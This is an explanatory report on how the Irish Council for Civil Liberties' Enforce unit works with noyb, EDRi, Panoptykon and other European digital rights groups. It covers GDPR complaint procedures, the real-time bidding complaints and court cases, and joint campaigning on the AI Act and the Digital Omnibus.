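# How ICCL Enforce works with noyb, EDRi, Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech

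## The organisations and the law they use

Enforce is the digital rights unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation in Dublin. It works on online advertising, data protection and the regulation of AI, and does much of that work with other European groups: noyb in Vienna, the Panoptykon Foundation in Warsaw, Open Rights Group in London, and two networks, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and People vs Big Tech. They all use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. It allows people who think a company has misused their data to complain to a public regulator, the data protection authority, or to ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them.

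### Who they are

Enforce is a small part of ICCL, which also campaigns on police reform, racial profiling and Ireland's special security laws. ICCL's executive director is Joe O'Brien. In late 2025, ICCL's *Media Centre* page named two spokespeople for Enforce. Johnny Ryan, the unit's director, works on the GDPR, competition law and the advertising industry. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow, works on AI regulation and technologies that protect privacy.

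noyb (the name stands for "none of your business") is a litigation group. Its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended two successive arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and he still runs noyb as its unpaid managing director. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it has a team of twenty and 5,400 supporting members, and it filed 21 new complaints in 2025. By October 2026 noyb counted 890 cases in all, 408 of them pending. Its work has led to fines of about €2 billion, although regulators have yet to collect many of them because the companies have appealed. Where the law is unsettled, noyb builds a case meant to reach the EU's highest court. Where the law is clear and companies ignore it, noyb files in bulk, as it did with 101 complaints about data transfers to the US. It is also a "qualified entity" in Austria and Ireland,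 which means that it may bring collective court actions on behalf of consumers.

EDRi is an association of digital rights groups with an office in Brussels. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. Amber Sinha, who previously led the Centre for Internet and Society in India, became executive director in December 2025. The office had twenty staff in April 2026, seven of them working on policy. The office leads on lobbying the EU institutions and the members do most of the litigation, though EDRi took legal action of its own against Meta and X in 2025.

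The Panoptykon Foundation, which Katarzyna Szymielewicz co-founded in 2009, began with state surveillance in Poland and now also works on online advertising and social media recommender systems, which choose and rank what each user sees. Open Rights Group does similar work in the United Kingdom, on surveillance, data protection and free expression. Jim Killock became its executive director in 2009. Because of Brexit, it now works under a separate British version of the GDPR, and the UK regulator no longer takes part in the EU's joint procedure.

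People vs Big Tech is a looser campaign network whose participants range from anti-corruption groups to LGBTQ+ organisations and litigators. It publishes open letters, opinion polls and policy briefings, including one with Panoptykon on recommender systems. In *Join the fight for a better digital future*, the network tells prospective members that it has no leaders and works informally.

### How they are tied together

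These groups can all be called partners, but they owe each other different things. EDRi's *Our Network* lists ICCL as an affiliate, and Panoptykon and Open Rights Group as members. Members vote at the general assembly, have an equal say in EDRi's political positions, and can nominate someone for the board and vouch for new applicants. Affiliates cannot vote or nominate anyone for the board, but they can join the strategic discussions. They also get much the same practical help as members: the Brussels office's monitoring of EU policy, travel money, training, and two places on the mailing list instead of three.

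Affiliates must also pay an annual fee, keep internal matters confidential, follow EDRi's rules on who may speak in its name, and tell the Brussels office when they lobby at EU level. Because they only have to inform the office about lobbying, ICCL remains free to run its own campaigns and file its own complaints.

EDRi expects an affiliate to become a full member within two years unless there are compelling reasons against it. If the affiliate does not, the general assembly can make it an observer or expel it. ICCL has not yet become a full member. It was not among the five groups that Homo Digitalis, a Greek member of the network, listed as becoming full members at the 2026 assembly in Warsaw.

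noyb's position is harder to pin down. EDRi (2018) welcomed it as a member in May of that year, and it still appears among the 47 members in the annual report for 2025. By September 2026 it was missing from EDRi's network page. The likeliest reading is that noyb left at some point in 2026, but an out-of-date or faulty list would look the same.

Johnny Ryan, the director of Enforce, and Katarzyna Szymielewicz of Panoptykon both belong to noyb's general assembly, which elects its board. They are members as individual experts, a category noyb keeps separate from its institutional members, and neither ICCL nor Panoptykon is an institutional member. Ryan can therefore vote in noyb, though his organisation has no vote in EDRi.

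noyb, EDRi and ICCL signed an open letter against the European Commission's plans to reopen the GDPR, as Agence Europe reported in *Noyb believes European Commission is jeopardising fundamental rights of European citizens*. Signing a joint letter is the loosest way these groups work together, because it commits each of them only to the text.

### The route of a GDPR complaint

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An online identifier can be enough to identify someone, so the codes that advertisers attach to phones and browsers fall under the law. A person may complain about how their data is used to the authority in the country where they live, where they work or where the infringement took place.

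The European Union's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) makes clear that a report of an infringement that does not concern the reporter's own data does not count as a complaint. This is awkward for a campaigning organisation, which may know a great deal about an unlawful practice without being its victim. Usually, either somebody who works for the group complains about the use of their own data, or the group represents a member of the public under Article 80(1) of the GDPR. To represent someone, the group must be a properly constituted non-profit active in data protection and show that the person has given it a mandate. Article 80(2) allows each country to let such groups complain without a mandate.

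Many complaints then leave the country where they started. Processing is "cross-border" if a company handles the data through establishments in several EU countries, or if it has one establishment but its processing there substantially affects people in more than one country. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a single lead authority investigates these cases, and it is the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, but it can be another EU office if that office decides why and how the company uses data and has the power to carry out those decisions.

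The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit. The board's decision binds the lead authority.

A recent noyb case went through all of these stages. noyb complained to the Austrian authority, on behalf of an individual, about the cookie banners on the website of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. VRT is in Belgium, so the Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Belgian counterpart. The Belgian authority proposed to dismiss it for alleged abuse of the right to complain and the right to representation (EDPB, 2026). It also relied on Belgian case law, according to its own *European data protection authorities ask the Belgian DPA to investigate a complaint* (2026).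 The dispute went to the board, which ordered the Belgian authority in May 2026 to examine the merits.

The argument about abuse mattered more than the broadcaster's cookies, because any group that plans a campaign and then looks for complainants could have faced the same charge. The complaint was one of hundreds that noyb had lodged about cookies, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on EDPB ruling* (2026). Lawyers at the Irish firm McCann FitzGerald called the ruling "unwelcome news" for businesses.

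Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and several other large technology firms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority. If a person in Warsaw complains to the Polish authority about Instagram, the DPC will usually handle the case. The DPC's pace and attitude therefore shape enforcement across the EU.

Other authorities can correct the DPC, but slowly. In 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion over its data transfers to the United States, in a case that had begun ten years earlier. EDRi reported that the board had "largely overturned" the DPC's decision and insisted on the fine. EDRi is hardly neutral, since noyb was then a member and the case was Schrems's, but the ten years are not in dispute. Business lawyers make a similar complaint: Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* lists delays and inconsistent national procedures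 among the failings of the system in general.

The additional procedural rules are the EU's attempt to improve cross-border enforcement of the GDPR. The authority that receives a complaint will decide whether it is admissible, and that decision will bind the lead authority. Complainants will not need to deal with any authority other than the one they first wrote to. The lead authority will have deadlines for its draft decision, though a late decision will still be valid. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline after another authority has warned that people's rights need protection, the law will presume the urgency that the other authority needs to act by itself. The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, but it covers only cases that start after 2 April 2027. Everything that ICCL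 and its allies have filed so far runs under the older and more varied national procedures.

A group can also avoid the one-stop shop by suing a company directly in court. noyb thinks this is often the more powerful tool, but usually the more expensive one.

### Legitimate interest and purpose limitation

Two GDPR rules come up repeatedly in these groups' complaints. The first is that a company must have a legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one of six possible grounds. Another is legitimate interest, which allows a company to use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a genuine interest of the company or someone else, and if the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. For example, a shop that films its entrance to deter thieves does not have to ask each customer, because the interest is real and the intrusion is small. If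 the shop put the same camera in the changing rooms, it would still have an interest in stopping theft, but the customers' privacy would plainly outweigh it.

Most disputes over legitimate interest fall between the clearly lawful and the clearly unlawful. The company makes the first assessment itself, and a regulator may not look at it for years. Legitimate interest appeals to businesses because they can start with everybody's data and leave people to object, whereas a company that relies on consent must stop when people refuse. Meta relies on legitimate interest to train AI on its users' posts.

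Purpose limitation applies whichever legal ground a company relies on. A company must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. A gym that takes a member's phone number to announce cancelled classes cannot pass it to a firm that sells diet supplements. Some reuse is lawful. Unless the person has consented to the new use or a law provides for it, the company has to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one by considering how closely the two are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards exist. The rules are more lenient for statistics and scientific research.

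The rule can affect a whole line of business. *Oberster Gerichtshof*, a notice from noyb, reports that Austria's Supreme Court found the credit agency CRIF had broken it by collecting data from address publishers, and that millions of people are affected.

### What a small group gains from allies

A complaint needs a complainant, and a group in Dublin will mostly know people in Ireland. A partner in Poland can find a Polish complainant, write in Polish and follow Polish formalities, which matters because national law still decides things like the language and form of a complaint. Legally, the extra filing may add little against a very large platform, since an authority whose residents are substantially affected already has a say in the lead authority's draft decision. In practice it probably helps more, because the authority that receives the complaint has to answer to the complainant, who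 can go to a local court if nothing happens. A Stockholm court, for instance, confirmed that complainants in Sweden can request a decision after six months.

noyb chooses its ground with some care, comparing court fees, expertise and the average time that authorities take. ICCL has no offices abroad from which to do the same, so its choice of country depends on who is willing to file there. It does have something to offer in return, which is that it sits in the same city as the DPC, knows the Irish courts and can press the regulator in the Irish media.

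Changing a law in Brussels takes several years of meetings, drafts and amendments. EDRi's policy staff follow that process full time and pass on what they learn to both members and affiliates. The network can also take a public position in a national dispute. In December 2024, for example, EDRi wrote an open letter urging the Serbian government to stop using the spyware NoviSpy, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Defending online rights and freedoms*.

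Cooperation also helps the groups with costs. The first complaint is expensive because someone has to work out what a company's software does and which rules it breaks. Other groups can then translate and adapt the text at much lower cost, which is how the 2018 complaints about real-time bidding, the automated auction of advertising space, spread from Dublin and London. noyb runs a free database, GDPRhub, with more than 4,600 decisions and judgments, so a group in one country can look up how a regulator in another has ruled. EDRi has also begun to pass on grants. In 2025, six members received between €6,000 and €10,000 each, some of it for running costs, and eight, including Panoptykon, shared a little over €100,000 for work on holding platforms to account.

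noyb needs this kind of help least. It has data protection lawyers on its own staff and files in several countries by itself, which may be why so many of its complaints carry no other group's name.

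## The real-time bidding complaints

These groups' longest-running joint effort concerns real-time bidding (RTB), a type of advertising auction. From September 2018, Johnny Ryan and allies in more than a dozen countries complained to regulators that these auctions break the GDPR. One branch of the campaign ended in a partial court victory in Brussels in May 2025. Several others failed, and by early December 2026 the DPC had not announced a decision in the largest, which concerns Google.

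### How an auction works

When someone opens an article on a news site, the page usually has an empty space for an advertisement. The site's software sends a message, called a bid request, to an advertising exchange, which passes it to companies that buy space for advertisers. Each company compares the request with what it already knows about the reader and decides how much to bid. The highest bidder's advertisement appears, normally before the page has finished loading.

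Bidders will pay more if they know who is looking, so the bid request describes the person as well as the ad space. According to ICCL's *RTB online ad auctions*, the request includes what the person is reading, watching or listening to, where they are (sometimes down to GPS coordinates), and inferences about their health, religion, ethnicity, politics and sexuality. It also includes identification codes that let a company link it to earlier requests. If somebody reads about depression on one site and checks train times on another, a company that receives both requests can add both to the same profile.

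The legal case rests on the fact that every company invited to bid in an auction receives the data, although only one wins. According to an industry document in ICCL's file, there are "no technical measures" to limit what recipients do with the data. Xandr, an auction company that now belongs to Microsoft, allowed 1,647 companies to receive it in 2021. The GDPR requires "appropriate security", including protection against unauthorised use. The complainants argue that a system which broadcasts personal data to so many companies, with no way of following it afterwards, cannot meet that standard. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Mobilewalla, alleging that the data broker had kept data from auctions it had not won.

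In May 2022, ICCL estimated that real-time bidding auctions expose the average person's online activity and location 376 times a day in Europe and 747 times a day in the United States. Across everyone in both regions, that comes to 178 trillion broadcasts a year. ICCL considers these estimates low because the industry figures it used left out Facebook's and Amazon's auctions. The estimates cover only the number of broadcasts, each of which can reach anywhere from a few companies to thousands. They do not cover how many companies received the data, kept it or misused it.

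The consent pop-ups on European websites are part of the same system. Many of them run on the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a voluntary standard that the trade association IAB Europe developed so that websites and advertisers could collect consent in the same way. Lewis Silkin (2025) describes it as particularly relevant to companies that use OpenRTB, the industry's common auction protocol. When a visitor accepts or refuses, the pop-up software records the choices in a short code, the TC String, which is sent with the bid request. Each recipient is supposed to read the code and respect the visitor's choices.

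### How the coalition formed

According to ICCL, Ryan first took his concerns to the Irish and British regulators while he worked at PageFair, an advertising technology company. By September 2018 he had moved to Brave, which makes a web browser that blocks trackers. On 12 September his solicitors filed a complaint with the DPC, and Jim Killock of Open Rights Group and the academic Michael Veale filed a matching one with the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

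The Irish complaint named IAB Europe and Google, which runs its own auction system, Authorized Buyers. In *Ryan v Data Protection Commission*, the judge, Binchy (2024), set out the complaint's three main claims: that the auctions gather far more information than advertising needs, that the industry cannot control the information after broadcasting it, and that the information often reveals characteristics such as ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation. In 2019 Ryan's solicitors added that Google's system involved 2,033 companies, 833 of which served or measured advertisements in Europe.

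The complaint initially described industry practices without alleging that anyone had misused Ryan's own data, which was a weakness under the GDPR. Ryan supplied evidence about his own data in September 2019, and in January 2020 the DPC confirmed that it was treating the case as a complaint.

By then the complaint had spread. Panoptykon filed in Poland in January 2019. Complaints in nine EU countries followed that June, according to The Star's *Google faces privacy complaints in France, Germany, seven other EU countries* (2019). ICCL's file lists 25 parallel complainants, including the British ones. It marks 17 as coordinated by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a network of national rights groups, including the Estonian Human Rights Centre and Homo Digitalis in Greece. The others include the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and the researchers Jef Ausloos and Pierre Dewitte. ICCL became the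 base of the campaign only in August 2020, when Ryan joined the organisation.

The groups shared technical evidence, which was the most expensive part of the work. Complainants in other countries relied on Ryan's technical report on how the auctions operate, and he later sent regulators several more rounds of evidence. ICCL's file includes the industry's own lists of categories, which cover sexuality, politics and ethnicity. In Belgium the complainants also shared their lawyers, Frederic Debusseré and Ruben Roex of the Brussels firm Timelex, who later wrote *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* (2025). But each group had to find its own complainant, deal with its own regulator and decide whether to go to court when the regulator did nothing.

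### The objections

Brave had a commercial interest in the outcome. It competes with Google's browser, and in 2019 it launched an advertising business that does not use these auctions, so a ruling against RTB would have hurt its rivals. This was a good reason to check Ryan's evidence but a weaker reason to dismiss it, because much of the evidence consisted of technical documents that Google and the industry bodies wrote. Rights groups with no product to sell made the same complaint, and Ryan has now pursued it for much longer at ICCL than at Brave.

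The industry denied that the auctions were unlawful in themselves. When the DPC opened an inquiry into Google in May 2019, a Google spokesman said that buyers on its system "are subject to stringent policies and standards", TechCentral reported. IAB Europe argued that a technical standard does not break the law and that the companies using it are responsible for what they do. Google's answer does not fully address the complaint, because a policy can forbid buyers to keep the data, but Google would still need a way to check whether they obeyed.

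The DPC has also questioned one of ICCL's more alarming points. *Irish Google adtech case differs from smartphone data probe, official says* (Newman, 2025) quotes a DPC official as saying that Google's system "does not disclose precise location data to third parties". MLex, the news service that published it, understood that Google gives location only at city level. Both statements may be right, because ICCL's reference to GPS coordinates covers the whole industry. That reference does not mean that every bid request on Google's system reveals someone's precise location.

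### The Belgian case

The Belgian Data Protection Authority took over the part of the dispute that concerned IAB Europe, because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. Ryan coordinated the complainants. Borncity's *Belgian court* lists them as Ryan himself, Katarzyna Szymielewicz of Panoptykon, Ausloos, Dewitte, Bits of Freedom and the Ligue des Droits Humains, a Belgian rights group.

On 2 February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled in the complainants' favour, fining IAB Europe €250,000 over the TCF and giving it two months to produce a plan for complying with the law. The other authorities concerned endorsed the decision. The fine was tiny for an industry that ICCL values at more than $117 billion, and the plan mattered more because it could have changed how consent works on a large part of the web. The complainants wanted to read the plan and comment on it, and they took the authority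 to court when it did not let them.

IAB Europe appealed to the Markets Court in Brussels, which in September 2022 asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the TC String is personal data and whether IAB Europe is responsible for it. On 7 March 2024, the Court of Justice held that the string, which records a person's preferences, is personal data because a company can link it to an identifiable person by combining it with an identifier such as their device's IP address. The Digital Omnibus could unsettle that conclusion if it narrows the definition of personal data. The Court also held that IAB Europe is a "joint controller" because it sets the rules that companies using the framework follow. This means that it shares legal responsibility for the string with those companies.

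The Markets Court gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025. As Freshfields explain, the court annulled the regulator's decision but replaced it with its own, which endorsed most of the regulator's findings and imposed the same €250,000 fine. The complainants established that IAB Europe had broken the GDPR, in particular by processing the strings without a valid legal ground.

According to Lexgo, the court found no evidence that IAB Europe controlled how companies use data in the auctions after the consent stage, so it is not responsible for that use. This was a considerable win for IAB Europe, because the original complaint was mainly about what happens to the data after the broadcast. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* points out that the court also did not directly address the duties of the other companies in the chain.

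Ryan said the judgment showed that the consent system "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans", as quoted in MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court*. The judgment does support him on the pop-ups. If the framework does not comply with the GDPR, companies that rely on it for consent have a serious problem. But the judgment did not ban RTB, and the security claim against the auctions remains undecided. Its more immediate effect was a search for replacements. By August 2025 a German professor had proposed an alternative to the TCF, according to LexisNexis' *EU advertising consent after Brussels Market Court* (2025).

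### Britain and Poland

In the British case, the ICO published a report in June 2019 that, in ICCL's account, confirmed the complainants' evidence. But the ICO took no action against the companies and closed the complaint in 2020. Killock and Veale asked a tribunal to make it do more, and lost in 2021. The Upper Tribunal held that it could order the ICO to deal with a neglected complaint, but could not rule on whether the ICO had reached the right result. After Brexit, no other authority could object to the result either.

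Poland's data protection authority could not rule separately against the Polish complaint's main targets, Google and IAB Europe, because it is the lead authority for neither. But the complaint brought Szymielewicz into the Belgian case, so Panoptykon shared in that result. Like the other complainants, Panoptykon has to wait for the DPC to decide on Google.

### Hamburg and Dublin

ICCL also tried to bypass the regulators by suing in Hamburg in June 2021. It sued IAB Tech Lab, which maintains the technical standards for the auctions (Reuters, *Irish civil rights group to file privacy lawsuit over online ads*, 2021). Xandr was another defendant. The court dismissed the case on procedural grounds in February 2024 without deciding whether the auctions are lawful. ICCL has since won permission to bring a collective action in Ireland over Microsoft's auctions.

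In Dublin, the dispute was about the scope of the DPC's Google inquiry, which opened on 22 May 2019. The inquiry covers whether Google has a legal ground for the auctions, whether it tells people enough about them, and how long it keeps the data, but not security, which Ryan's solicitors called his "principal concern". The DPC said it would finish the inquiry and then return to whatever was left of his complaint. In March 2022 Ryan asked the High Court to order the DPC to investigate security straight away.

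He lost there in August 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in June 2024. Binchy accepted that a regulator must handle every complaint, but held that it may choose the order. He also thought the inquiry already covered most of the substance. Google's system sends the data out on purpose, unlike the leaks and break-ins in an ordinary security complaint, so whether Google may do that is largely a question of legal grounds and transparency. If the inquiry found no legal ground, the DPC would very likely make Google stop.

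Ryan answered that Google might fix its legal basis, for instance by changing how it asks for consent, and then keep broadcasting data. This is a strong point, because consent does not excuse a company from keeping data secure. But the courts decided only that the DPC could postpone the question of whether Google's system is secure, and they did not have to answer it themselves.

How much later is still unclear. In 2023 the High Court noted that the inquiry had reached the preliminary draft decision stage. More than two years afterwards, *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says* (Newman, 2025) reported that Dale Sunderland, one of the DPC's three commissioners, still expected preliminary conclusions in the first quarter of 2026. The DPC's annual report for 2025 does not list the inquiry among the large cross-border cases that finished or reached a key stage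 that year. Ryan had not argued in court that the inquiry itself was taking unreasonably long, and Binchy thought him wise not to, given its complexity, but that argument would be easier to make now.

The DPC fined Google €403 million in September 2026, but in a separate case about location data. *Ireland's DPC fines Google 2,951 days after demanding an urgent answer* (Rijo, 2026) traces that case to August 2018, when the DPC said it had asked Google for an "urgent response". On the day of the fine, Ryan posted the old statement online and counted the days since it was made. Even a decision on RTB would not end the matter quickly, because an Irish court must confirm each fine before the DPC can collect it. In 2025 the DPC imposed more than €530 million in fines and collected €125,000.

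### What filing in many countries achieved

In principle, Ryan's complaint alone might have been nearly enough. It named both Google and IAB Europe, and the one-stop shop would have sent the IAB Europe part to Brussels even if nobody else had filed. The additional complainants probably made the Belgian case safer, because the DPC and Ryan disagreed about whether his first filing counted as a complaint at all. With several complainants, some of them Belgian, the case did not depend on how that disagreement was resolved.

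In Ireland the extra complaints partly backfired. The DPC had received several, all based on Ryan's report and raising the same issues, and argued that a single inquiry into the whole system was the most efficient way to deal with them. The High Court accepted this as one reason to let Ryan's own complaint wait.

Both sides also cited decisions from other countries. In February 2022 Ryan's solicitors told the DPC that the Belgian authority had found that the TCF lacked security, and that the same reasoning applied to Google. The DPC replied that the Belgian decision concerned a kind of data manipulation that Ryan had not alleged. The DPC cited Killock and Veale's defeat in the British tribunal as support for its own discretion. Binchy was reluctant to rely on that ruling because the parties had not explained how far British law differed from the GDPR.

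The campaign's main protection against delay was having targets in different countries. Thirty complaints about Google alone would have depended on the DPC and produced no decision after eight years. The complaint against IAB Europe went to a regulator willing to decide it and led to the campaign's one significant win.

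## Joint positions on AI law and social media algorithms

The advertising complaints rest on a law already in force. The same groups also try to influence laws that the EU is still writing or revising, mostly by agreeing on a joint text and collecting signatures for it. ICCL has helped write some of these texts, only signed others, and not signed several that its closest allies did.

### The AI Act

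The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans some uses and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. EDRi and its allies published two large joint statements while the EU institutions were negotiating the law.

In November 2021, 115 organisations signed a statement on the Commission's original proposal. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists ten groups that drafted it, including EDRi and Panoptykon. ICCL signed but was not one of the drafters. The groups wanted full bans on social scoring, emotion recognition, predictive policing and several other uses. They also objected to the law's basic design, which sorted AI systems into risk categories in advance. They called this "dysfunctional" because a system's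 danger also depends on where and how it is used.

By July 2023 ICCL had begun to help draft joint positions. The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had recently started "trilogues", the closed-door talks that settle the final text of an EU law. Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* lists ICCL and Panoptykon among its 13 drafting organisations. It lists 150 names in all, a few of them twice.

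Many of the 2023 demands were about redress. The groups wanted people to know when AI had contributed to a decision about them, and to be able to complain to a national authority. They wanted public interest organisations to be able to complain without acting for a specific victim. They also wanted anyone planning to use a high-risk system to publish an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights and register the use in a public database beforehand.

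On state surveillance, the groups asked for bans on biometric identification in public places, on emotion recognition, on predictive policing and on AI risk profiles of migrants. They opposed a blanket exemption for national security. They also wanted clear duties for providers of general-purpose AI, so that smaller companies building on those systems would not carry most of the burden.

The coalition also opposed a step that negotiators had added to the classification of high-risk systems, which would let developers judge for themselves whether their products posed a "significant" risk. The groups asked for a return to the Commission's original method, which they described as clear and objective, although they had attacked it in 2021. This was less inconsistent than it looks, because by 2023 the realistic alternative was worse.

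They lost that argument, and the adopted Act allows a provider to assess its own system as not high-risk, although the provider must then enter it in an EU database. The groups also got much less than they wanted on emotion recognition, which the Act bans only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* points out that the law still permits its use on "people on the move", meaning migrants and refugees. It also criticises the fact that EU companies can still make surveillance technology that affects people outside the EU, which the groups had tried to bring under the Act in the 2023 statement.

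The result on complaints was better. Any person or organisation with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, so a group like ICCL does not have to find a victim first, as it usually does under the GDPR. But the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision, so much depends on how willing and able the authority is to act.

Kris Shrishak focused on this weakness when he argued, on behalf of ICCL alone, that enforcement of the Act must be independent and well funded. The 2021 coalition had also asked for adequate resources for enforcement bodies, but the 2023 demands do not mention funding. ICCL's long wait for the DPC probably explains why it keeps raising the matter. Its contribution to the 2023 statement is unclear because 13 organisations drafted it and none of the demands is attributed to a particular group.

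### The three-group letter on the Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and several other digital laws, including the ePrivacy rules, which limit access to the information on people's phones and computers. On 10 November, after drafts had leaked, EDRi, ICCL and noyb were the only signatories of a letter to the two commissioners responsible, Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath.

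The three groups accepted that EU digital laws should be consistent with each other. But in noyb's *Open letter* (2025), they argued that the draft went far beyond simplification, and that the Commission had neither gathered enough evidence nor assessed the effects of such deep changes.

Their most basic objection was to the Commission's proposal to make the definition of personal data depend more on who holds the data. For example, an advertising company might receive a code that it cannot link to anybody, although another company could. Under the proposal, the code might not be personal data in the first company's hands, and the GDPR would then not apply to what that company did with it. This directly threatened the advertising complaints, which depend on such codes being personal data.

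The groups also defended the protection of inferred sensitive data. The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, religion, politics or sexuality, and companies often infer these details without asking. For example, if location data shows a phone at a dialysis clinic three times a week, a company can infer fairly reliably that its owner has kidney disease. If the stricter rules covered only information that states such facts openly, they would not apply to much of the profiling behind online advertising.

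The draft treated training AI models as a legitimate interest, so companies would not need to ask for consent. noyb called this a "blank check" for AI companies. The three groups also objected to a delay in penalties under the AI Act, which would have given companies less reason to comply on time.

A much broader coalition followed with a letter three days later. noyb counted 127 organisations at the time, and EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) lists 133, including ICCL, noyb, Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech. This letter has less legal detail and stronger language. The signatories warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and asked the Commission to stop reopening the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules and the AI Act altogether. They cited an investigation in which journalists used commercially traded location data to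 trace EU officials to their homes.

### The Commission's case

The Commission said the package would cut the cost of complying with overlapping rules. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the promised saving as €5 billion by 2029. The Commission also wanted fewer cookie banners, because people who see them all day stop reading them. It said the changes to the GDPR would preserve "the same level of data protection", a phrase that also appears in a Council of the EU working text.

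Part of this case is sound, and critics accepted some of it. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, welcomed the effort to make the rules more uniform but urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data. Campaigners liked automated privacy signals, which would let people set their choice once in a browser or phone instead of answering a banner on every site. In Check My Ads' *Open letter to the Council of the European Union*, from June 2026, 21 groups called these signals the clearest example of genuine simplification in the package and were alarmed by reports that the Council had dropped them.

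The AI clause is harder to defend as simplification. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. The sample is small and covers one industry in one country, but the reform is supposed to make these people's work easier. noyb adds that most European companies lack both the data and the capital to benefit as much as their American rivals, which weakens the argument about competitiveness.

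### What became of the two proposals

The Commission had split the package in two, and the part on AI moved faster. It was mainly meant to give companies more time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes would help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions.

In July 2025, before there was a formal proposal, 43 organisations signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), opposing any delay. They noted that industry was asking for a postponement because technical standards were late, although industry was largely responsible for writing them. In April 2026, just before the trilogue, 40 groups tried again. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* records one limited success by then. The Parliament and the Council had both rejected the Commission's plan to stop registering systems whose providers judge them not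 to be high-risk, but both still wanted to remove some of the information from the register, including the provider's reason for the exemption.

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The amended law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Leaseurope, the European association of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The campaigners failed to prevent this delay, which was the main issue. The law also adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

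The negotiations on the data provisions went in their favour at first. In February 2026 EDRi, writing in its own name, asked the Council to send the whole package back to the Commission, or at least to carry out the missing impact assessment itself (EDRi, 2026). The Council did not send it back, but it began to remove the most disputed provisions. By mid-April the member states had taken an explicit position against the AI clause, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A compromise text of 21 May left out three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR, including the AI clause and the new definition of personal data, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

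Then Ireland took over the presidency of the Council in July. The presidency rotates every six months, and the country that holds it leads the negotiations between governments and drafts the compromises. On 21 September noyb published a leaked Irish draft that put the AI clause back. Under that text, companies could train and run AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, including data that people entered years ago and data about people who have never used an AI product.

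Critics blamed Ireland's dependence on technology companies. Two firms, understood to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of the country's corporate tax in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, said the draft went further than the Commission had. The presidency replied that it was seeking an agreement that would fully uphold privacy. Barry Colfer, of a Dublin research institute, thought Ireland's position simply reflected the divisions within the EU.

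Ireland is probably not solely to blame. Germany and other large countries supported the idea, and the 21 groups that wrote in June were already worried that the Council would reverse course. Cyprus still held the presidency then. But the presidency chooses what to propose, and this draft restored a clause that the governments had removed only a few months earlier.

The Council of the EU adopted its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. The Belgian ruling that a record of someone's consent choices is personal data is therefore safer than it was a year ago. The AI clause stayed in, now as Article 88bis, and the Council would also allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with new safeguards. It also listed cases in which websites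 would not need consent for cookies, such as measuring their audience. The June letter had warned against reducing cookie banners in this way.

noyb's *AI*, a notice from two days after the vote, described the result as "digital expropriation". Max Schrems argued that the text would generally place the profits of AI companies above people's rights. The clause does mention the right to object and the duty to put the GDPR into practice. noyb answered that both would apply anyway, so mentioning them adds no protection. That is a fair reply, but it also means that noyb exaggerated when it said that companies could use the data with "virtually no restrictions". The more important change is that a company would no longer have to show, case by case, that its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned.

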